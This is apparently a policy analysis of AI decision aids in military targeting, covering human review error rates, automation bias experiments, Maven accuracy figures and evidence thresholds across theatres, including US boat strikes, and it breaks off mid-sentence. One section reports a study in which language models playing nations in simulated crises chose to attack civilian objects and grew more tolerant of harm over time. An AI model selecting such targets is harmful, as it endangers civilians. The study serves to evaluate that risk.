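An analyst who checks a decision aid's output acts as a second test with two error rates of its own, since reviewers approve some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones. Armed forces usually name human review as their main safeguard against a decision aid's mistakes, but its value depends on how much time reviewers have and whether they have information the software lacks.

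### The reviewer as a filter

If an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 20, and one who catches 10% leaves 90. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers and also counts the correct recommendations they reject.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct ones rejected | Errors approved | Correct ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
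|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 50% | 20 | 450 | 4.3% |
| Hurried | 10% | 1% | 90 | 891 | 9.2% |
| Arbitrary | 10% | 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

The arbitrary reviewer rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so an approval adds no evidence and review only reduces the number of strikes. The hurried reviewer does slightly better, with 91% of approvals correct, but the earlier formula required 95% for an attack on a minor fighter.

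A headquarters cannot show that its review catches errors by citing how often staff reject recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who arbitrarily rejects one in ten has the same rejection rate as a perfect reviewer who rejects exactly the 100 errors. To tell them apart, the headquarters would have to run an exercise, mix in recommendations it knows to be wrong, and count how many the reviewers catch.

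### Time and independence

According to Just Security, US forces reportedly selected ten times as many targets on the first day of the war with Iran as they could have processed before Maven. Unless the number of reviewers also grew tenfold, each target got less attention.

When a team reviews ten times as many recommendations in the same time, the number of errors it misses can rise much more than tenfold. A team with 100 working hours can spend an hour on each of 100 recommendations or six minutes on each of 1,000. If a tenth of the recommendations are wrong in both cases, and the team catches 80% of errors with an hour per recommendation but only 10% with six minutes, the number it misses rises from 2 to 90. Nobody has published catch rates like these for a real headquarters. Some targets need only a glance, so staff could save their hours for the difficult ones.

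An Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, which is close to no review. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, wrote that such approvals gave the software's decisions "a veneer of authorization".

Extra time does little to help a reviewer who reads the same file as the software. Suppose 60 of the software's 100 errors come from an outdated database that the reviewer also trusts. The reviewer will miss those 60 however long the review lasts, and one who catches 80% of the other 40 will still approve 68 errors.

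To address this problem, a bill before the US House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That is a sensible start, but the database that mislabelled the school in Minab was maintained largely by hand, so it might well have counted as such a source. The second source has to be able to reveal mistakes in the first.

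The knowledge a reviewer needs also depends on what the software has done. Devitt (2022), a study of moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, distinguishes systems that perceive objects from systems that combine sources into a theory of who is meeting at a place and why. A reviewer can check a label such as "bridge" by looking at the picture, but to check a theory, the reviewer has to know when the software tends to combine its sources badly.

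Devitt gives a medical example. A model built to predict serious Covid learned from scans of patients who were standing up or lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be very ill, so the model based its predictions on posture instead of disease. A doctor who saw only the risk score could not have noticed this.

### Which disagreements end in a wrongful attack

People and software can check each other. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes "protective AI", which would recognise only what a force must not attack, such as a tent with a red cross or a person surrendering. The paper lists every combination of what an object is, what the operator thinks it is and what the machine classes it as, and assumes that either the operator or the machine can block an attack. The last column here shows what happens with an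 ordinary decision aid, which cannot block an attack, if the operator keeps to their own view.

| The object is | Operator's view | Machine's view | If either can block | If only the operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Spared | Spared |
| Protected | Protected | Target | Spared | Spared |
| Protected | Target | Protected | Spared | **Wrongly attacked** |
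| Protected | Target | Target | **Wrongly attacked** | **Wrongly attacked** |
| Lawful target | Protected | Protected | Target missed | Target missed |
| Lawful target | Protected | Target | Target missed | Target missed |
| Lawful target | Target | Protected | Target missed | Attacked |
| Lawful target | Target | Target | Attacked | Attacked |

When either the operator or the AI aid can block an attack, a protected object is wrongly attacked only if both mistake it for a target. When the aid is only advisory, a wrongful attack can also happen because the operator overrules a correct warning. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike had the power to overrule warnings.

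A machine veto can prevent wrongful attacks, but its false warnings also stop lawful ones. Suppose there are 100 protected buildings and 900 lawful targets. The operator and the machine each fail to recognise 20% of the protected buildings and mistake 10% of the lawful targets for protected ones, and their errors are independent. An operator alone would wrongly attack 20 protected buildings and hit 810 lawful targets. With a machine veto, wrongful attacks would fall to 4 and lawful ones to 729.

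The veto therefore prevents attacks on 16 protected buildings and 81 lawful targets. It is worth having if a mistaken attack does more than about five times as much harm as a correct one does good. Many planned strikes on buildings would meet that condition, but a battery firing at incoming missiles usually would not.

These figures don't hold if the operator and the machine fail for the same reason. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to see a coloured marking such as a red cross. Software that reads the same infrared image may miss it too, and then the veto would not prevent the strike. An enemy could also paint a red cross on a tank to trigger the veto. Devitt and colleagues propose that the software compare the marking with the vehicle's shape and with reports of where aid convoys are.

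### Maven's test results

The only widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers have had more than two years since then to improve the software, so these figures are a poor guide to the version that US forces used in Iran. Air Force Times still relied on them in its 2026 coverage of the war.

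The figures also combine false positives with missed threats. Random guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so a test with results below 30% must have had more categories or counted objects that Maven failed to detect.

Even so, the 2024 rates show how a reviewer should use a less accurate system. Over 1,000 objects, an analyst who accepted every label from Maven would be wrong 400 times, compared with 160 times for one who ignored it. If the analyst's and Maven's errors were independent, the analyst would be right at least 89% of the time when the two agreed. When they disagreed, the analyst would be right in roughly 68% to 78% of cases and Maven in about a fifth.

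At those rates an analyst would never gain by switching to Maven's answer. The software would help by finding objects quickly and showing which 430 to 500 of them to check again. A newer version that outperformed analysts would reverse this advice, which is one reason reviewers need current test results for the conditions they work in.

Reviewing the software's flags does not reveal objects it has missed. Air Force Times reports that Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike with a human operator, who has to search the ground separately to find the rest.

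That search takes skill, which analysts may lose if software does most of the searching. Two senators, Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, want the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put their proposal into its draft defence bill. The 84% figure is for analysts who had learned to identify objects themselves, and their successors may not do as well.

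### Errors people make without AI

People misidentify targets without AI often enough to weaken human review as a safeguard. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. In some, commanders had deliberately accepted the harm in exchange for a military gain. The vast majority came from human error, even though the forces carried out legal and policy reviews of every strike.

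The main mistakes people made were missing signs that civilians were present and attacking civilians they took for fighters. Misidentification often began when someone linked a piece of intelligence to the wrong person or place, or read hostile intent into ordinary behaviour. In most of the incidents, the force had gaps in its knowledge of civilian life in the area. A reviewer whose file covers the enemy but not the civilians nearby is likely to have the same gaps.

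Haste also worsened human decisions. Most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen happened during dynamic targeting, in which staff arrange strikes at short notice against targets that were not on the day's plan. Staff in a hurry may not check the list of protected sites.

The 2,000 incidents are not enough to calculate a human error rate, because nobody has published the number of strikes in which people identified the target correctly. But they do show which errors to test reviewers on. For example, an exercise that mostly asks reviewers to identify lorries in blurred images would reveal little about whether they notice a family in the next building.

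These incidents are also the best argument for decision aids. If people overlook civilians when they are tired or rushed, software designed only to detect civilians could catch some of their mistakes. Devitt and colleagues showed that a standard object-recognition program could find red crosses on tents and trucks in video of a mobile hospital, but the demonstration does not measure how many it would miss in a war.

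### When people follow advice and when they reject it

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the usual explanation for weak review. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest security experiment on it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

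Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make military reviewers trust the AI more without improving their judgement. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained officers may behave differently.

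Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also from 2024. In two experiments simulating drone missions, more than 500 participants judged whether briefly shown figures were enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and then decided whether to fire. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their judgements in most of these cases and became much less accurate as a result.

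Someone who is right 70% of the time should usually defer to an aid that is right 90% of the time, so changing one's mind is not a fault in itself. The participants' mistake was to treat random advice as if it were good, though they had little to judge it by except how intelligent the robot seemed. Seeing a confidence score does not necessarily help reviewers. The Air Force targeting aid that turned out to be right about a quarter of the time had reported 90% confidence. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times.

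People also reject advice that is correct. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants received recommendations to help them make predictions. Some could adjust the recommendations before submitting an answer, and on average their adjustments made the answers less accurate. They adjusted a recommendation less often when they thought an algorithm had produced it, although the recommendations were almost identical whatever their supposed source.

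The option to adjust also made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm and more confident in their predictions. If officers react the same way, adding a human reviewer could increase a headquarters' use of the software and its confidence in its targets without improving the targets. However, the task was not military, and the difference in accuracy between algorithmic and human advice was not statistically significant.

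The crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data, while the Patriot crews in 2003 accepted wrong classifications. A force that tells reviewers only to be more sceptical may exchange one of these errors for the other, as the suspicious reviewer in the first table does. Reviewers need to know when the aid tends to fail, so that they can be more sceptical in those cases.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns against applying criticisms of one kind of military AI to another. By the same reasoning, results from a drone game or a forecasting task are only suggestive for an analyst who looks at satellite images all day. The paper also mentions action bias (the pull towards acting instead of waiting) and framing effects (where the way software presents the options changes the choice). A screen that offers three ways to strike a building and no option to find out more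 could produce both.

### A test of language models

Framing matters most when the software drafts the plan. Several Pentagon projects use large language models to propose courses of action to commanders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets such models select when nobody reviews their choices. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, selecting targets over many turns.

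All three models chose to attack civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on. The average on Drinkall's measure of simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

Review and model choice both matter. If a careful reviewer caught 80% of Llama's civilian strikes, about 0.7 per simulation would remain. A hurried reviewer who caught 10% of Gemini's would leave about 0.8, so the better model with poor review would do slightly more harm than the worse model with good review.

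A simulation like this can rank models under identical conditions and reveal tendencies that a single question would miss, such as the drift towards greater harm, but it cannot predict an error rate in war. Drinkall used general-purpose models without military adaptation, and newer ones have since replaced them. The study also did not compare the models with officers, so it does not show whether people in the same crises would have chosen fewer civilian targets.

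### Whether approval amounts to control

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none representing the armed forces.

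Campaigners had already taken a harder line in June, when more than 200 groups and individuals called on states and companies to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain" in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). They argued that a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting and risks "rubber-stamping" killing, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). "Cannot" is too strong, because a reviewer with time and independent information could stop many wrongful strikes, but there is no public evidence that reviewers in Iran had either.

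The military replies that commanders decide. A panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran* noted that Admiral Cooper has said humans make the final decisions to strike. Karen Gibson, a retired general who was Central Command's director of intelligence, said that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, "will ultimately be held responsible". David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the standard is whether people "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force". President Trump has also said that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

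This reply is partly persuasive, because a commander who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to insist on proper checks, and investigators have someone to question afterwards. But it only addresses who makes the decision, and the witnesses were worried about how well that person can make it. A careful reviewer and a hurried one both make the final decision, but the hurried one approves 90 wrongful strikes.

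Devitt argues that people who cannot critically engage with an AI system's output are not informed enough to be responsible for the result. Such engagement is hard in battle. Society may still punish these people, while those who built and deployed the system escape blame. Devitt makes an exception for people who kept themselves uninformed, which could cover a commander who bypasses a warning to save time.

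British parliamentarians reached a similar view of non-military automated decisions in general. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses a September 2026 committee report that found the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. An analyst who would miss a daily quota by rejecting a target has little permission or power to reject it.

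These conditions are more useful than a demand for "human oversight" alone because an inspector can check how many minutes a reviewer had, which sources they opened, and how often their rejections were upheld. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that the phrase "human oversight" is too vague to use in designing or evaluating a system.

Such an inspection depends on records that may not exist. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US military said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A force that cannot tell whether software recommended a target also cannot count the errors its reviewers caught or the correct warnings they overruled.

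## How thresholds differ between theatres

American forces need different amounts of evidence in different places before using lethal force, partly because different law applies and partly because some mistakes have worse consequences than others. The table compares five settings. It describes US practice except in the third row, which gives the human rights law standard.

| Setting | Legal basis | Evidence threshold | Who approves | What a mistake costs |
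|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between states | Law of armed conflict | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate | Commanders, sometimes quite junior ones | Dead civilians, or dead troops if they wrongly hold fire |
| Counterterrorism strikes away from battlefields | A 2001 act of Congress or self-defence, often with the host state's consent | "Near certainty" that no non-combatant will be hurt; the standard for the target has varied | The President, or commanders within limits set in Washington | Dead civilians and an angry host government |
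| Peace operations and policing | Human rights law, plus a UN mandate for UN peacekeepers | An honest belief, for good reasons, that only lethal force can protect life | Usually the person holding the weapon | A death that the state must investigate |
| Counter-drone defence at home | Domestic law on protecting military sites | The "totality of circumstances" | The local commander | Usually a drone; at worst, people in a light aircraft or on the ground |
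| Strikes on suspected drug boats | Self-defence and a disputed armed conflict with cartels | "Reasonable certainty" that the men aboard belong to a listed group or are affiliated with one | Hegseth in 2025, Southern Command's commander by May 2026 | Three or four deaths per boat |

### War and policing

The rules can be loosest in a war between states, because troops may attack enemy forces on sight. Just Security explains that a government fighting a near-equal power might let troops fire as soon as they meet a designated enemy, and let fairly junior commanders use weapons that normally need approval from above. This is reasonable near the front, where many of the vehicles belong to the enemy's army and a missed threat can destroy a whole unit. Neither reason applies to a building far from any fighting, like the school in Minab, so even one war needs more than one threshold.

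Human rights law is much stricter. *U.S. Strikes Three Boats in the Pacific* (2025) cites a legal briefing's view that, when there are no active hostilities, states must try arrest before using lethal force. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Police may not shoot someone for belonging to a group, so matching a face to a membership list does not justify firing. Officers can use the match only to decide whom to watch or arrest.

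The best-known case on how sure soldiers must be before they fire is *McCann v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA because they believed the three were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three was armed or carried a detonator, and their car held no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had presented working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties. A decision aid that displays "car bomb" with no indication of doubt could put soldiers in the same position.

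Peacekeepers often work under similar limits, although a UN mandate may let them use force to protect civilians as well as themselves. These limits also have drawbacks, as French troops found in the Central African Republic.

### Near certainty and its successors

Counterterrorism strikes away from battlefields have features of both war and policing. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) treated the targets as lawful under the law of armed conflict but borrowed a good deal from policing. Agencies could kill only if capture was not feasible, the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and no other reasonable alternative existed. They also had to meet the near-certainty standard, which later administrations partly kept.

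| Policy | Certainty about the target | Certainty about non-combatants | The President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Near certainty that this is the lawful target and is at the place | Near certainty that none will be hurt | Decides on each operational plan |
| 2017 | Blacked out in the published text | Near certainty | Must approve any new group; other proposals can stop at a lower level |
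| 2022 | Near certainty that the person belongs to an approved group | Near certainty | Approves each named person |
| 2025 | The 2017 policy again | The 2017 policy again | The 2017 policy again |

The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) replaced plans with "operating principles", which could cover a long campaign. Commanders in the field could then choose attacks that fitted the principles, according to Gulf News. The 2017 text also moved the test of imminence from people to organisations, so it was enough that a group was engaged in hostilities against the United States or posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to it. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which President Biden adopted in October 2022, the named person had to pose such a threat. A model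 that scores people for membership can help with the 2017 test, but it helps much less with the 2022 test, which depends on what a particular member is likely to do.

On 30 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the 2022 memorandum and restored the 2017 rules, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. In February Hegseth signed a directive for US Africa Command that gave commanders more say over whom to strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* quotes a senior defence official as saying the change brought a "lower threshold required to strike", a wider choice of targets and a greater risk of killing civilians by mistake. Hegseth shared the story with the comment "Correct". Commanders no longer need case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025).

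It is unclear which threshold was lowered. The reinstated text still requires near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed. The standard for the target's presence may be lower than in 2013, but that passage is redacted. The official may also have meant the approval process or the seniority of the targets, since strikes under Biden had typically focused on leaders.

None of the texts puts a number on near certainty. In its analysis of the 2022 rules, Just Security called the term's practical meaning an open question because a strike in Somalia under the same standard had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty, though one such case proves little. If near certainty means 95%, and a strike only just meets the standard for both the target and non-combatants, the chance that both judgements are right is about 90% (0.95 × 0.95, if the errors are independent). About 10 in 100 such strikes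 would then involve at least one wrong judgement. At 99%, about two in 100 would.

An older American practice was easier to check. CBS News describes a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when commanders needed two independent forms of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved group, and no contradictory intelligence. Seven decision-makers had to agree. An inspector can verify each condition, although they don't guarantee near certainty. In the earlier example of a town where 2% of residents were fighters, a person with two independent flags had only a 62% probability of being a fighter. The requirement for no contradictory intelligence may have been the most useful, since it would have covered a case like the 2019 note on Minab.

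Every version of the policy allows exceptions. The 2013 text allowed them in "extraordinary circumstances", and the later ones let agencies propose variations. The 2017 and 2022 texts also exempt self-defence, including the defence of partner forces, and this exemption matters more for software. According to US Africa Command, the regional headquarters can usually authorise a defensive strike without asking the White House. Suppose a decision aid predicts that a militia is about to attack a partner's base. If the commander accepts the warning, the strike no longer has to meet the near-certainty rules, and the broad American definition of "imminent" makes the warning easier to accept. Evidence that is too weak for a planned strike may then be enough for a defensive one.

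### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the United States has attacked small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts 73 disclosed strikes by 30 November 2026 and cites an Associated Press total of at least 246 dead.

The US government gives two legal grounds for its boat strikes. It claims self-defence in its 2026 report to Congress, and in a secret Justice Department memo it argues that the country is in an armed conflict with 24 listed groups. Under international case law, an armed conflict requires organised parties and intense fighting, and Just Security concludes that crime does not qualify even when it is violent. *Killing Spree* (2026), a report by the Latin America advocacy group WOLA, treats the strikes as law enforcement. On that view,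 they are unlawful however strong the evidence of smuggling, because a boat carrying cocaine poses no imminent threat to life and the Coast Guard can stop it.

According to Washington Post reporting that WOLA quotes, the order of 5 August 2025 requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members of a listed group or "affiliated with" one. It does not require positive identification of any individual. Reasonable certainty is also the American standard on an ordinary battlefield, but there it applies to whether someone is a legitimate military target. Membership or affiliation is a looser test, so the same degree of certainty is much easier to reach.

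The threshold for the boat strikes seems very loose. Representative Sara Jacobs said after a Pentagon briefing that a connection could be "as much as three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. If each person has 50 contacts, three hops can reach 125,000 people. Responsible Statecraft's *Does the Pentagon even know who its boat strikes are killing?* reports that the targeters use three criteria and that evidence of narcotics on the boat is not one of them.

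Much of the remaining evidence that outsiders know about is weak. Southern Command said the boat it hit on 30 November was using established trafficking routes. Fishermen may use the same waters, and residents told the New York Times that traffickers' boats and fishing boats often look identical. People familiar with the traffic say boats that take drugs out commonly bring passengers back. The families of two Trinidadians killed in October 2025 say the men had been working on Venezuelan farms and were heading home.

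The test is harder to meet when more people are aboard. If each of three men has an independent 90% chance of being an affiliate, the chance that all three are is 73%. For the 11 people on the first boat, it would be 31%. The chances are not fully independent, because strong evidence about the boat is also evidence about everyone in it, though it is weaker evidence about a passenger than about the captain.

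The only public error rate comes from the Coast Guard, which found no contraband on about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion during 13 months in 2024 and 2025. At the same rate, about 15 of the 73 boats, carrying roughly 50 people, would have had no drugs. The real figure may be lower if the military waits for better intelligence, or higher because it does not require evidence of drugs. The Coast Guard's mistaken stops killed no one. If trying to stop a boat carries only a 10% risk that it escapes, the formula for waiting requires 91% certainty before a strike, even if killing an innocent crew is no worse than letting a guilty one escape.

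US forces have rescued three survivors of the boat strikes, and none has faced charges. Representative Adam Smith told Pentagon briefers that "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them". That reverses the usual rule that a harsher measure needs stronger evidence. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), the Pentagon's latest casualty report claims that the strikes killed no civilians. That claim is only as reliable as the label "affiliate", because if the label covers everyone on a boat, none of the dead would be counted as civilians.

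Strikes have reportedly been approved at or near the top of the chain of command. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, identifies Hegseth as the "target engagement authority". NPR's *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Southern Command was attributing strikes to its commander, General Francis Donovan. Senior approval does little to correct a loose criterion, because the senior official applies the same criterion.

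### Drones over American bases

On 8 December 2025 Hegseth signed new guidance on drones near military sites in the United States, replacing about ten older memoranda. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on the guidance, counts "unauthorized surveillance" as a threat. Commanders may act beyond the fence line and judge the "totality of circumstances". The department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own bases.

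This idea of a threat is much broader than hostile intent, and a hobbyist filming a runway could meet it. The low threshold is still easy to defend when a mistake would destroy only a drone. If bringing down a harmless drone costs $1,000 and an attack would destroy $1 million of equipment, r is 1/1,000, and balancing the two costs permits action when the probability of an attack is about 0.1%.

That figure applies only if nobody is aboard or underneath. Software that is good at spotting small objects near a base may still mistake a distant light aircraft for a nearby drone. Commanders therefore need to judge separately how sure they are that the object is uncrewed and how sure they are that it is hostile. They should be nearly certain that it is uncrewed before anyone uses a missile or a gun, but their confidence that it is hostile can be very low. The method also matters, since taking over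 a drone's controls usually does less damage than shooting it down over a housing estate. The fact sheet allows commanders to consider every kind of system and leaves such choices to them.

### What Hegseth and Cooper told the troops

Hegseth's public statements show the same preference for commanders' discretion. He told generals and admirals at Quantico in September 2025 that he wanted "just common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters", and in March 2026 he again rejected "stupid rules of engagement". Admiral Cooper of Central Command sent his forces a memo dated 26 May with a very different emphasis. *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), the Breaking Defense article that revealed the memo in June, quotes its instruction to "distinguish between those who fight and those who do not". Cooper added that the law of armed conflict "is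 not a constraint on our lethality".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A defence secretary can loosen rules of engagement that are stricter than the law without permitting anything illegal, and Cooper was restating the law itself. His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. The memo sets no evidence threshold, and the passages that Breaking Defense quotes do not restore any rule that Hegseth removed. Hegseth's promise of "no quarter" on 13 March went beyond loosening the rules of engagement, because refusing to take prisoners is a war crime regardless of those rules.

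The statements may matter most where the written standard is vague. An officer who has to decide whether 85% is "reasonable certainty" will probably be guided by what superiors praise, and by a lawyer's advice if one is available. If those influences change, the same rule can permit more than it did before. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded to Hegseth's March remarks by noting that he had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth had said that he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief".

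### Misidentification and accepted civilian deaths

Discussions of acceptable error often confuse the probability that the attacker has misidentified the target with the number of bystanders the attacker is prepared to kill when the identification is right. American planners called the second number a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It normally marks the point at which a strike needs more senior approval.

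Few limits on the number of civilians a strike may be expected to kill are public. Abraham's investigation of Lavender quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Gersten said the limit was 30 for a target like Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. The near-certainty rules amount to a limit of zero, with exceptions.

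The reported Israeli thresholds for civilian deaths are far higher. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war in Gaza the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked. It reportedly accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. The IDF replied that it assesses the expected harm of each strike and does not attack when that harm would be excessive.

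The table shows what each number contributes over 100 strikes on individuals, assuming every strike kills the person aimed at and the maximum number of bystanders allowed.

| Correct identifications | Bystanders accepted per strike | Civilians killed as bystanders | Civilians killed as supposed militants | Total civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
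| 95% | 15 | 1,500 | 5 | 1,505 |
| 90% | 15 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,510 |

Halving the rate of misidentification halves civilian deaths when the accepted number of such deaths is zero, but reduces them by only a third of one per cent when it is 15. A military that accepts 15 could therefore buy a much more accurate targeting aid, report its accuracy truthfully and still kill almost as many civilians as before.

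The two numbers also interact. In the last row, the ten mistaken strikes kill 160 civilians and no militants, so they bring no military advantage that could make the deaths proportionate. Planners who count the full value of a militant's death for every name on a list overstate the benefit by the share of names that are wrong.

### Why one cut-off cannot serve every theatre

Suppose a force requires 95% certainty, or odds of 19 to 1, in every theatre. Where half of the candidates are targets, the odds start at 1 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the evidence must favour "target" by 19 to 1. Where 2% are targets, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the evidence must favour "target" by 19 × 49, or 931 to 1.

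For 95% of its flags to be correct, an aid that finds 90% of real targets could wrongly flag about one in 21 non-targets in the first theatre but only about one in 1,000 in the second. To reach the same 95% using independent sources, each nine times as likely to indicate "target" for a real target as for a non-target, the staff would need two sources in the first theatre and four in the second.

The earlier aid for telling missile launchers from lorries shows what happens to a score.

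| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Evidence needed for 95% certainty | Score that supplies it | Launchers that score at least that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 to 1 | 77.1 | 32% |
| 10% | 171 to 1 | 93.6 | 6% |
| 2% | 931 to 1 | None | None |

In the last row, even a score of 100 gives only an 89% probability that a vehicle is a launcher. No cut-off on this aid can give 95% certainty there, so the staff would need other evidence for every strike. If they kept the cut-off from the first row, a vehicle that just reached it would have a 28% chance of being a launcher. Conversely, a force that used a cut-off of 93.6 in a major battle would ignore 94% of the launchers, including many that it had ample reason to attack.

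Theatres also differ in how much certainty they require, which can widen or narrow the gap in how much evidence they need. A base commander dealing with an uncrewed drone may need very little evidence even if hostile drones are rare. A counterterrorism strike needs the strongest evidence because the base rate is low and the strike requires near certainty. If near certainty means 99% rather than 95%, the required likelihood ratio where 2% of candidates are targets rises from 931 to 4,851.

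Staff who know only that the share is between 1% and 4% can still tell that a previously adequate cut-off of 19 to 1 is too low. Reaching 95% certainty requires evidence of 456 to 1 if the share is 4%, and 1,881 to 1 if it is 1%.

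## Writing a decision aid into the rules

A force that uses one decision aid in several theatres must decide how much weight to give its output in each. American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI, according to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News. Rules of engagement could set such limits, and a theatre commander would not have to wait for Congress to add them, because American commanders may already tighten the rules for planned attacks.

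### What a rule could specify

The most basic choice is whether a flag alone can ever justify an attack. In the earlier example of a town of 10,000 people, a flag was right only about 16% of the time, which supports banning planned strikes based on a flag alone. If the rule only requires "a second source", staff could satisfy it with almost anything, so it has to name the sources that count. These might be a recent image that the aid has not processed, if the target is a building, or a witness report that does not depend on the same phone as the flag, if the target is a person.

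The theatre command is the natural choice to be responsible for the cut-off, because base rates and the harm a mistake does differ between theatres. A brigade could demand more evidence than the theatre command does, but never less. Demanding more evidence doesn't always mean raising the cut-off. At a checkpoint where a flag only makes soldiers signal earlier, a higher cut-off gives them less warning and does little to protect drivers. The rule should therefore state what a flag leads to before it gives the cut-off. It should also tie the cut-off to one version of the software, since an update can change what a score of 80 means.

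For a heavy attack, the command could approve a looser setting in advance and have it expire after, say, twelve hours unless someone renews it. Without an expiry, staff may leave the setting on long after the attack has ended.

Records should cover the targets that people rejected as well as those they approved. For each one, staff would log the software version, the score, the cut-off, the date of every source and the minutes the reviewer spent. They would later add what the target turned out to be, if known, because nobody can calculate an error rate without it.

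### Two specimen rules

Both rules here are invented illustrations. A rule for the checkpoint might read:

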